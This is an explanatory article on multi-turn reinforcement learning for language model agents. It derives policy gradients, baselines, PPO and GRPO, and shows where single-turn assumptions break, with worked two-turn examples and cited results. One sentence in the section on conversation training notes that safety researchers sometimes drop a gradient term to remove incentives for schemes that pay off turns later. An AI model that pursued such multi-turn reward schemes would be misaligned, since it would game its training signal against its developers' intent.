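# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language model agents, and where single-turn policy-gradient derivations fail

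## How policy gradients train a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models after the initial training on text. For some years, the model usually wrote one response to one prompt, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, and a program or a second model scored it. A language model agent runs searches, reads the results, calls programs and asks the user questions, and dozens of these exchanges may pass before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains the model on the whole attempt.

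Most agent training uses policy-gradient methods, and researchers adapted the popular versions to language models with a single response in mind. The basic identity behind these methods still holds over many turns. But practical algorithms add assumptions to improve speed or stability, and some that are safe for one response are wrong over twenty turns.

### The vocabulary, and a two-turn example

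A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given the context. The usual notation for the probability of output $y$ given context $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable parameters, the only thing that training changes.

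A *turn* is one complete output of the model, after which the environment (a tool, a website, a user) replies. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task: the prompt, all the model's turns and all the replies. Sampling a trajectory is called a *rollout*. The *state* at a given turn is everything that affects what happens next, and most authors take it to be the whole history so far. The *context* is the text the model receives at that turn, which may be a shortened version of the history.

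The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines the *return* as the cumulative reward. The *return-to-go* is the part of that sum from the present turn to the end. An agent often receives a single reward at the end, 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. In that case, the return-to-go is the same at every turn. Textbooks often reduce later rewards by a discount factor. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training almost always omits the discount because the score applies to the whole response. He adds that discounting may matter again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions with separate consequences.

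The remaining terms are easier with numbers attached. Suppose an agent has two turns in which to answer a factual question. At turn 1 it either looks the fact up or guesses, with probability 0.5 each. At turn 2 it writes its answer either carefully or hastily, again with probability 0.5 each. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The chance of success depends on both choices:

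| Turn 1 | Success if turn 2 is careful | Success if turn 2 is hasty | Value after turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Guess | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the *value* of each state, written $V(s)$, which is the expected return-to-go from that state if the agent keeps following its current policy. The value is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.9$ after a lookup and 0.3 after a guess. At the start, where the agent is equally likely to look up or guess, it is 0.6. A state's value depends on the policy, so if the agent learned to always answer carefully, the value after a lookup would rise to 0.95 even though the environment had not changed.

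The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same state. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues write it as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return-to-go after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the policy's average from $s$. Looking the fact up has an advantage of $0.9 - 0.6 = +0.3$, and guessing has an advantage of $-0.3$. At the second turn, a careful answer has an advantage of $+0.05$ and a hasty one $-0.05$, whether the agent looked the fact up or guessed. The first choice therefore affects the expected return six times as much as the second. A careful answer after a guess fails about two times in three, but its advantage is still positive because it is compared only with what else the agent could have done from that state.

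### One prompt and one response

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for small neural networks, and the argument for a language model is the same. Take one prompt $x$, one response $y$ and one reward $R(x,y)$. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward,

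$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every response the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute it. What training needs is the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so the derivative falls only on the probability:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

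This is still a sum over all responses, and it is not an average that sampling could estimate. The log-derivative trick repairs that. For any positive function, the derivative of its logarithm is its own derivative divided by itself, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

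The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model generates, so we can train the model by sampling some responses, scoring them, and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The scorer can be anything, such as a program that checks the answer or a person, because the algorithm never differentiates it.

One more step makes this computable. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

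$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<k}$ means the tokens before the $k$-th. A language model already computes these token probabilities when it generates text. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sum in terms of sequential decisions, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is always the current state with that token appended.

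### Baselines and critics

REINFORCE is correct on average and very noisy. The second turn of the example, after a lookup, shows how noisy. Treat it as a single-response task with two possible responses, and let one parameter $\theta$ set the probability of the careful one through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with $\theta = 0$ so that $p = 0.5$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+0.5$ for the careful response and $-0.5$ for the hasty one. The expected gradient is

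$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.025,$$

a small push toward care, as it should be. A single sample, however, yields $+0.5$, $-0.5$ or zero. The standard deviation is about 0.47, nineteen times the signal. Both responses usually succeed, so both usually get a hard push upward, and only the slight difference between the pushes carries any information.

A *baseline* is a number $b$ that the algorithm subtracts from the return before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability. With $b = 0.9$, the value of this state, the expected gradient is still $0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.15. The baseline therefore reduces the number of samples needed for the standard error to equal the expected gradient from 359 to 35.

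The expectation stays put for any $b$, and the proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the derivative of their sum is zero. We can pull $b$ out of the sum only if $b$ does not depend on the response that the algorithm is scoring, and Williams makes this a condition of the method. If the baseline were the response's own reward, for example, every update would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

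The baseline can be any function of the state. Sutton and colleagues point out that the choice does not change the gradient but can greatly change the variance of its estimate, and they recommend the best available estimate of $V(s)$. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) goes further and calls $V(s)$ the variance-minimizing choice. This is exactly right in the example, where both responses have gradients of equal size, and a good approximation elsewhere.

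In practice, the developer estimates $V(s)$ in one of two ways. The first is to train a *critic*, a second model that learns alongside the policy to predict the returns that actually follow. The second is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each. The two most widely used algorithms differ mainly in which of these methods they use.

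### PPO

REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for a single update and then throws it away, because the derivation calls for samples from the current policy and the update has just changed the policy. With a large language model, sampling is expensive, and one would like to take several steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that doing this with the plain formula lacks justification and often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy, PPO, is to maximize a different quantity, which for the tokens of a language model reads

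$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_k\Big[ \min\big( \rho_k A_k,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_k \big) \Big], \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

$L$ is the average, over all tokens $k$ in the batch, of the smaller of two products. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy. The *importance ratio* $\rho_k$ is the token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25 has a ratio of 1.25. $A_k$ is the token's estimated advantage. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

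Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped products, clipping removes a token's gradient only after its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction for this batch. If the token with ratio 1.25 has a positive advantage, the clipped product, which uses 1.2, is smaller. That product doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, a ratio of 1.25 means that the updates have raised the token's probability when they should have lowered it. The unclipped product is then smaller, and its gradient still lowers the probability.

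At the first step on a new batch, every ratio equals 1 and the gradient of $L$ is the ordinary policy gradient with advantages in place of rewards. After that, $L$ is a *surrogate objective*, which the algorithm maximizes in place of the true expected reward because the two agree near the old policy. According to Lambert, practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch.

Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was $-0.39$, though a single task, which involved a simulated running animal, made it negative. The best of several versions that penalized changes to the policy averaged 0.74. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units. These results are decent evidence for clipping in robot control, the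 field from which language model training adopted it.

The advantages in PPO come from a critic. A popular method, generalized advantage estimation, measures how the critic's estimate changes at each token and combines those changes over the rest of the response. Versions of PPO for language models also include a *KL penalty* for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. In Shen and colleagues' formulation, the last token receives the response's whole score, and every token, including the last, has $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ subtracted from its reward, where $\beta$ ("beta") sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is meant to discourage odd text that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

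### GRPO

A critic for a language model is usually another language model of about the same size, with the memory bill to match. It also has a hard job, since it must predict a value at every token while the only real score comes after the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does away with it. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt and scores each against the group:

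$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In words, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of $+0.58$ and the failure gets $-1.73$. Every token in a response receives that response's number. The full objective is

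$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|} \Big\{ \min\big( \rho_{i,k} \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,k}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i \big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \Big\} \Bigg].$$

The outermost $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from a dataset and over groups of responses sampled from the old policy. The factor $1/G$ with its sum averages over the group. The factor $1/|y_i|$ with its sum averages over the tokens of response $i$, so responses carry equal weight regardless of length. The braces contain PPO's clipped term, where $\rho_{i,k}$ is the importance ratio of token $k$ in response $i$. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, follows this term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over text that the current model generates, of the current model's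 log-probability minus the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. GRPO estimates it token by token as $u - \log u - 1$, which is never negative, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's.

Mishra and colleagues derive the core of GRPO as REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. This average estimates $V$ at the prompt, the one state that all the responses share, and it is a good baseline for a single response with a single score at the end. The average includes each response's own reward, which violates an assumption of the one-line proof, but this only scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, a reduction of under two percent with 64 responses. Dividing by the standard deviation departs further from REINFORCE, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all responses succeed or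 almost all fail.

The original experiment in *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 school and competition maths questions, with 64 responses to each, a limit of 1,024 tokens and $\beta = 0.04$. It made one update per batch, so every importance ratio was still 1 when it computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect. In effect, the algorithm was REINFORCE with a group baseline, some rescaling and a KL penalty.

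### What single-turn practice adds

Agent training adopted this formula almost unchanged. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve maths problems with tools, replaces the single response in *DeepSeekMath*'s formula with a whole tool-using trajectory, and divides by the trajectory's length instead of the response's. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) states the same objective for its own tool-using model. Both omit the KL term, as Lambert notes developers of reasoning models commonly do. Once the training code masks out the tools' output, the formula treats a twenty-turn trajectory the same way as one long response.

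REINFORCE itself needs little more than samples from the current policy and a baseline that ignores the action. Single-turn practice surrounds it with six further premises:

1. The prompts do not depend on the policy: they come from a fixed distribution, independently of one another, as Williams already assumed of his networks' inputs.
2. The outputs that the algorithm compares with one another all start from the same state.
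3. Dividing by length does no harm, although the factor $1/|y_i|$ comes, as Lambert observes, from common implementation practice and not from a formal derivation.
4. The data are fresh, or so nearly fresh that a clipped ratio on each token makes up for the difference.
5. The context in training equals the context in acting, so that the update evaluates each token given exactly the text that preceded it when the model wrote it.
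6. The KL penalty has a simple closed-form optimum, a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$.

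## What the derivation proves when there are several turns

All six premises are additions to REINFORCE, which itself needs only a sampled output, a score and the log-derivative trick. These are enough for twenty turns as well as for one response, provided that the sample is the whole trajectory.

### The environment drops out of the gradient

Write $x$ for the prompt, $a_t$ for the model's output at turn $t$, $o_t$ for the environment's reply, and $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$, meaning the prompt and every earlier output and reply. The model and the environment alternate, so the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ turns is

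$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the chance of drawing that prompt, and $P$ is the chance that the environment gives that reply. Nobody knows $P$ for a live website, but it turns out not to matter. The log-derivative trick turns the gradient of the expected return into the average of $R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, and the logarithm splits the product into a sum:

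$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \rho(x)}_{=0} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{=0}.$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in neither $\rho$ nor $P$, so those derivatives are zero. A search engine returns the same pages for the same query, whatever the weights of the model that typed it. Shen and colleagues derive the policy-gradient identity this way:

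$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

The derivation is exact for any number of turns, even if the environment is random or has hidden state, such as files on a disk. The environment still affects the average, which is taken over trajectories that the agent and the real environment produce together. The derivation requires only that training doesn't alter the environment. If a simulated user shares the agent's weights, for example, $P$ changes with $\theta$ and the last sum stays in the gradient.

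The two-turn example confirms the formula. Let $p$ be the probability of a lookup and $q$ the probability of a careful answer. The example's four success rates fit the expression

$$J = 0.25 + 0.6\,p + 0.1\,q,$$

so the derivative of success is 0.6 with respect to $p$ and 0.1 with respect to $q$. If a logistic parameter sets each probability, as before, both derivatives shrink by a factor of $0.5 \times 0.5$, to 0.15 and 0.025. The policy-gradient formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ for the first turn, which agrees.

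### Why training code masks the environment's text

Training code stores a trajectory as one string of tokens, and a language model assigns a probability to every token, including those a tool wrote. The single-response formula sums over every token after the prompt, so a developer who applies it unchanged adds terms of the form $R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is the tool's output. The derivation does not contain these terms.

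These terms don't average to zero. The one-line proof for baselines requires the model to sample the outputs, but the tool's text comes from $P$. With a baseline in place, the extra terms train the model to raise the probability it assigns to pages from successful attempts and lower it for pages from failed ones. These updates don't change which pages the search engine returns for a given query, but they do change the weights the model uses to choose its next query.

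The remedy is a mask, a list with 1 for each token that the model wrote and 0 for each token that it did not. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer factual questions by querying a search engine, which returned three Wikipedia passages per query. The model had at most four actions per question and earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference exactly. Jin and colleagues applied the mask to the clipped term and the KL term, and divided by the number of unmasked tokens. They also trained models without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real search engine with a simulated one, includes a similar comparison. The scores are averages over seven sets of questions, in percent:

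| Source | Model | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| *ZeroSearch* | Llama-3.2-3B | 36.1 | 34.5 |

The masked version does better in all three rows, but the size of the gap varies a lot, and none of the comparisons has error bars. Jin and colleagues call the masked version consistently better, which is a slight overstatement, since the unmasked version scored higher on two of the seven sets with the 3B model. Still, there is no mathematical reason to include these terms in the policy gradient, and nothing is lost by masking them. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks them, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask segment by segment during the rollout and having the code check it.

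The rule applies only to terms that the reward multiplies. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) kept GRPO on the model's own tokens and added a separate loss for predicting what a terminal would print in response to the model's commands. This loss has a fixed weight of 0.05 whatever the reward, so the model also learns what its commands do from failed attempts. At a weight of 0.2, training could collapse into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks with five attempts each, the extra loss raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 12 successes to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter one from 23 to 48.

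It is less clear how far this generalizes. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) added the same loss to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations. Its single-attempt success rate fell from 12.3% to 9.6%, while its chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. They propose instead predicting the terminal's output during the demonstration stage and then running ordinary GRPO. That raised single-attempt success from 5.6% to 7.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 12.3% to 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

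### One reward at the end

With a single reward $R$ at the end, the return-to-go never changes, so a developer can regard the whole trajectory as one action, or each turn, or each token, and the gradient estimate is the same:

$$R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = R \sum_{t} \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k}),$$

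where $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of turn $t$. The three expressions are equal on every sample, so they have the same variance as well as the same average. The choice starts to matter only when something else depends on it, such as a critic that estimates a value at each turn or a clipping rule that treats each token separately.

*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects a claim Jang made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He had suggested that multi-step reinforcement learning for language models has higher variance than single-step, because variance grows quadratically with length. The erratum says the quadratic growth depends on the length of the text, however one divides it into actions. The variance of a sum of $T$ terms contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so in the worst case it grows like $T^2$.

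That worst case is rather special. The covariances arise only from the way the reward depends on pairs of choices. If every attempt earned the same reward, they would all be zero, because the gradient of a later token's log-probability averages to zero given everything before that token.

The two estimators differ when there are intermediate rewards. The whole-trajectory version multiplies each turn's term by all the rewards, including those earned before that turn, while the return-to-go version leaves the earlier ones out. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is the same. Once the history is fixed, an earlier reward is a constant that the next action cannot change, so it acts as a baseline.

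Jang concludes that the multi-step version should then have lower variance. If the agent in the two-turn example also gets a reward of 1 for doing a lookup at the first turn, the expected gradient for the second turn is 0.025 with either estimator. The standard deviation, however, is 0.71 with the whole return and 0.39 with the return-to-go, so the return-to-go version needs less than a third as many samples for the same precision.

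This is the usual outcome, but it isn't guaranteed. If the first turn instead carried a fixed penalty of 0.6, the whole return would have the lower standard deviation, 0.24, because the penalty happens to cancel the average success rate, acting as a good baseline. A developer can get the same benefit deliberately by subtracting a baseline.

Jang says laboratories score whole trajectories anyway because nobody has a reliable way to score the pieces. For example, whether code passes its tests depends on the finished program.

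### What goes missing when each turn is a fresh prompt

Software for single-turn training will accept a twenty-turn record as twenty prompts with twenty responses. The developer cuts the record before each output $a_t$, treats the history $h_t$ as a prompt from a fixed dataset, and scores $a_t$ by the reward $r_t$ that immediately follows it. The update is then the average of $\sum_t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$.

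In the two-turn example, both a lookup and a guess earn nothing at the first turn. Every first-turn term is therefore zero, although the true derivative of success with respect to the lookup probability is 0.6. To find the missing part, write the expected return as a sum over the possible histories at turn 2, with $d_\theta(h_2)$ for the probability of reaching each, and apply the product rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{h_2} \nabla_\theta d_\theta(h_2)\, V(h_2) + \sum_{h_2} d_\theta(h_2)\, \nabla_\theta V(h_2).$$

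The right-hand sum describes how to do better from the situations the agent already reaches, and fresh-prompt training computes it correctly. The left-hand sum describes how to reach better situations, and it disappears if we assume that the prompts do not depend on the policy. In the example, a lookup leads to a state worth 0.9 and a guess leads to one worth 0.3, so the left-hand sum contributes $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$.

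In this example, if each turn had its own parameter, fresh-prompt training would eventually make every answer careful but leave the lookup probability at one half. Success would rise from 0.60 to only 0.65, whereas training with the full gradient would raise it to 0.95.

If each lookup also carries a penalty of 0.05, the only first-turn reward is negative, so fresh-prompt training drives the lookup probability to zero. Success then falls to 0.35, well below where it started, because the benefit of a lookup, which is twelve times the penalty, comes in a later turn.

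Return-to-go restores the missing term. Without the fee, the first turn's weight changes from $r_1$ to $r_1 + r_2$, which averages 0.9 after a lookup and 0.3 after a guess. The expected gradient becomes 0.15, the correct value. Methods that give the final score to every token of a trajectory, as *AgentMath* does, therefore avoid this error, which arises only when a method splits the trajectory and scores the pieces separately.

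A similar error is common in training on conversations. As *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) explains, single-turn methods for learning from human feedback often convert a dialogue into one long context and optimize only the last reply, so the earlier replies receive no gradient. The contexts also come from a stored dataset, and they may differ from the conversations the model has to continue after training, which its own earlier replies have shaped. *CollabLLM* (2025) frames the goal for chat assistants as modelling "the causal effect of individual responses on long-term task success". Some safety researchers deliberately omit the term to remove the incentive for schemes that yield reward only several turns later.

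### Using a learned value as the single-turn reward

A developer can keep the single-turn software and still get the right gradient by replacing the immediate reward with $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the current policy's expected return-to-go after response $a$ in state $s$. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*. In the two-turn example, $Q$ is 0.9 for a lookup and 0.3 for a guess, the same first-turn weights that return-to-go gives on average.

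Their motivating case is a sales assistant at Meta. It suggests a message, a member of the business's staff sends, edits or ignores it, and the reward is 1 if the customer eventually does something like buying the product. Their algorithm, Iterative PPO, repeats a cycle:

1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations.
2. Train a model to predict the return that followed each response. This is ordinary regression, so existing code for fitting reward models will do it.
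3. Freeze that model and run standard single-turn PPO, with the recorded histories as prompts and the predicted return as the reward.
4. Deploy the new policy and start again, because $Q$ describes the old policy and is now out of date.

The first theorem of Jiang and colleagues concerns a new policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as the old one at every state, as measured by the old policy's $Q$. Such a policy has an expected return at least as high from every starting state. The proof rests on a standard result, the performance difference lemma, which without discounting reads

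$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'}\Big[ \sum_{t} A^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) \Big].$$

The total improvement is the sum of the old policy's advantages along trajectories that the new policy generates. If the new policy always looks up and answers carefully, the advantages are 0.30 and 0.05. They add up to 0.35, which is the rise from 0.60 to 0.95.

The difficult condition is "at every state", because the lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, while PPO trains on histories collected with the old one. A policy can choose better actions in those histories but then reach situations that were rare in them and do badly there.

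A second theorem allows for errors. At each state, it guarantees an average advantage of at least

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}} - \delta_s - 2\epsilon_Q,$$

where $\delta_s$ is how far PPO falls short of the best possible solution at state $s$, and $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the learned $Q$ over all states and responses. That is a demanding standard for a model that has seen only a sample of conversations. After a lookup in the example, a careful answer has a $Q$ of 0.95 and a hasty one 0.85. Errors of slightly more than 0.05 in opposite directions reverse the order, and PPO would then teach the agent to be hasty. At the first turn the errors would have to exceed 0.3.

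The KL term in this proof measures the distance from the previous round's policy. PPO code normally measures it from a frozen reference model instead. The previous round's policy would then incur a KL penalty after the first round, and the proof would need to change.

Jiang and colleagues discuss the coverage problem. If the deployed policy nearly always gives the same reply, the data contain almost nothing about the alternatives, so the learned $Q$ is unreliable for them. They suggest collecting data with more varied behaviour, for instance by prompting for random tones and lengths, but estimating the current policy's $Q$ from another policy's conversations requires more complicated methods. They acknowledge that the underlying recursion is classical. They report no experiments, but say tests on live traffic are in progress. Iterative PPO is a sound argument for reusing existing tools, but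 there is no evidence yet on whether the learned $Q$ is accurate enough.

### Copying an expert's turns

In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train on single turns but estimate no long-term value. They take successful trajectories from a stronger model, the expert, and give a reward of 1 whenever the trained model chooses the expert's action. The expert's choices substitute for the missing information about an action's later consequences. If the expert looks facts up, a lookup earns 1 immediately and the first-turn gradient is no longer zero.

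The analysis assumes that the environment is deterministic and that each task has a unique shortest solution. Under those assumptions, the probability of finishing in the fewest possible turns is the product of the probabilities of matching the expert at each turn. An agent that matches the expert 95% of the time has a 60% chance of a perfect run over ten turns and a 31% chance over twenty-three. An agent that makes a mistake and recovers counts as a failure in this analysis, although it may well complete the task.

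The derivation then proves that, with $n$ turns remaining, GRPO training reduces the probability of a perfect run by at most $4\delta n$, where $\delta$ bounds the difference between the model's behavior in a situation it meets in use and in a matching situation from training. This guarantee is weak because, with $\delta = 0.01$ and 23 turns, it allows that probability to fall by 0.92. Even with $\delta = 0$, the theorem shows only that training does not lower the probability.

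The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simulated cooking tasks, using about 100 trajectories per task from a 70-billion-parameter expert, and tested it in ten unfamiliar kitchens:

| Task (maximum steps) | Expert | After copying demonstrations | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger (10) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Cheeseburger (15) | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
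| Double cheeseburger (23) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The small model beat its teacher on two of the three tasks, probably in part because Hu and colleagues kept only the expert's successful and shortest runs. When they replaced half of the expert's actions with worse ones, success on the burger task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. They did not compare the method with reinforcement learning on whole trajectories, so the results don't show how much worse the shortcut performs, if at all.

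Matching an expert also gives every turn the same importance. In the two-turn example, the lookup and the careful answer would each earn a reward of 1, though the lookup matters six times as much. And the method needs an expert who already knows what to do, whereas Iterative PPO can in principle discover a strategy nobody has demonstrated.

### When one task sets the starting state of the next

The derivation dropped $\nabla_\theta \log \rho(x)$ because the starting prompt does not depend on the model. For many deployed agents, it does. Coding assistants and personal agents work through one task after another in the same session, and conversation, files and memory carry over. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts and stopped it at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused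 it in later tasks.

The policy-gradient identity still holds if the trajectory is the whole session. If each task counts as a separate episode, however, the gradient lacks the term that fresh-prompt training omits, which here covers the effect of one task on later tasks. For example, the agent gets no credit or blame for how a script it leaves behind affects later tasks.

Froger and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in fresh sessions and in sequences of up to forty tasks. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their usual scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. Across the three models, runs succeeded 77.2% of the time when they used scripts with a fixed limit and 86.7% when they used scripts that checked whether they had retrieved every record. This is only a correlation, since the two kinds of script may have been used on tasks of different difficulty.

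Seq-RL starts training in the middle of a session. The untrained model first works through a series of tasks until the history exceeds about 100,000 tokens, and a snapshot of the conversation and environment is then frozen. From each snapshot, the model being trained produces eight continuations, each covering the next six tasks. Freezing the snapshot makes the starting state independent of the current weights again, which simplifies the mathematics, and it takes much less compute than generating entire sessions. However, the histories never improve. The untrained model solved only about a quarter of the tasks in them, and the agent still trains on these histories after it has become much better.

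Each task's reward is 0.85 times its own score plus 0.15 times the average score of the later tasks in the continuation. The last task simply keeps its own score. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on assistant tasks and tested it on sequences of assistant tasks (the two GAIA2 columns) and of programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro), which were absent from the reinforcement learning. The figures are success rates in percent:

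| Training | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 84.4 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks, fresh session | 87.9 | 82.1 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a frozen history | 92.1 | 85.1 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks, fresh session | 90.1 | 85.1 | 36.9 |
| Six tasks after a frozen history, own scores only | 90.1 | 84.6 | 39.1 |
| Six tasks after a frozen history, with credit for later tasks | 92.5 | 86.3 | 42.0 |

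Most of the gain comes from training on realistic starting states. On the programming tasks, adding a frozen history to single-task training raises the score from 24.4 to 41.3. Adding credit for later tasks raises it by a further 1.7 to 2.9 points, but the confidence intervals overlap, so Froger and colleagues rightly call the evidence for this further gain limited.

The experiment also restored very little of the missing term. For the first of six tasks, the task itself has a weight of 0.85 and each later task has a weight of 0.03. The gradient of the session's total score would weight all six equally.

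## Comparing trajectories that have reached different states

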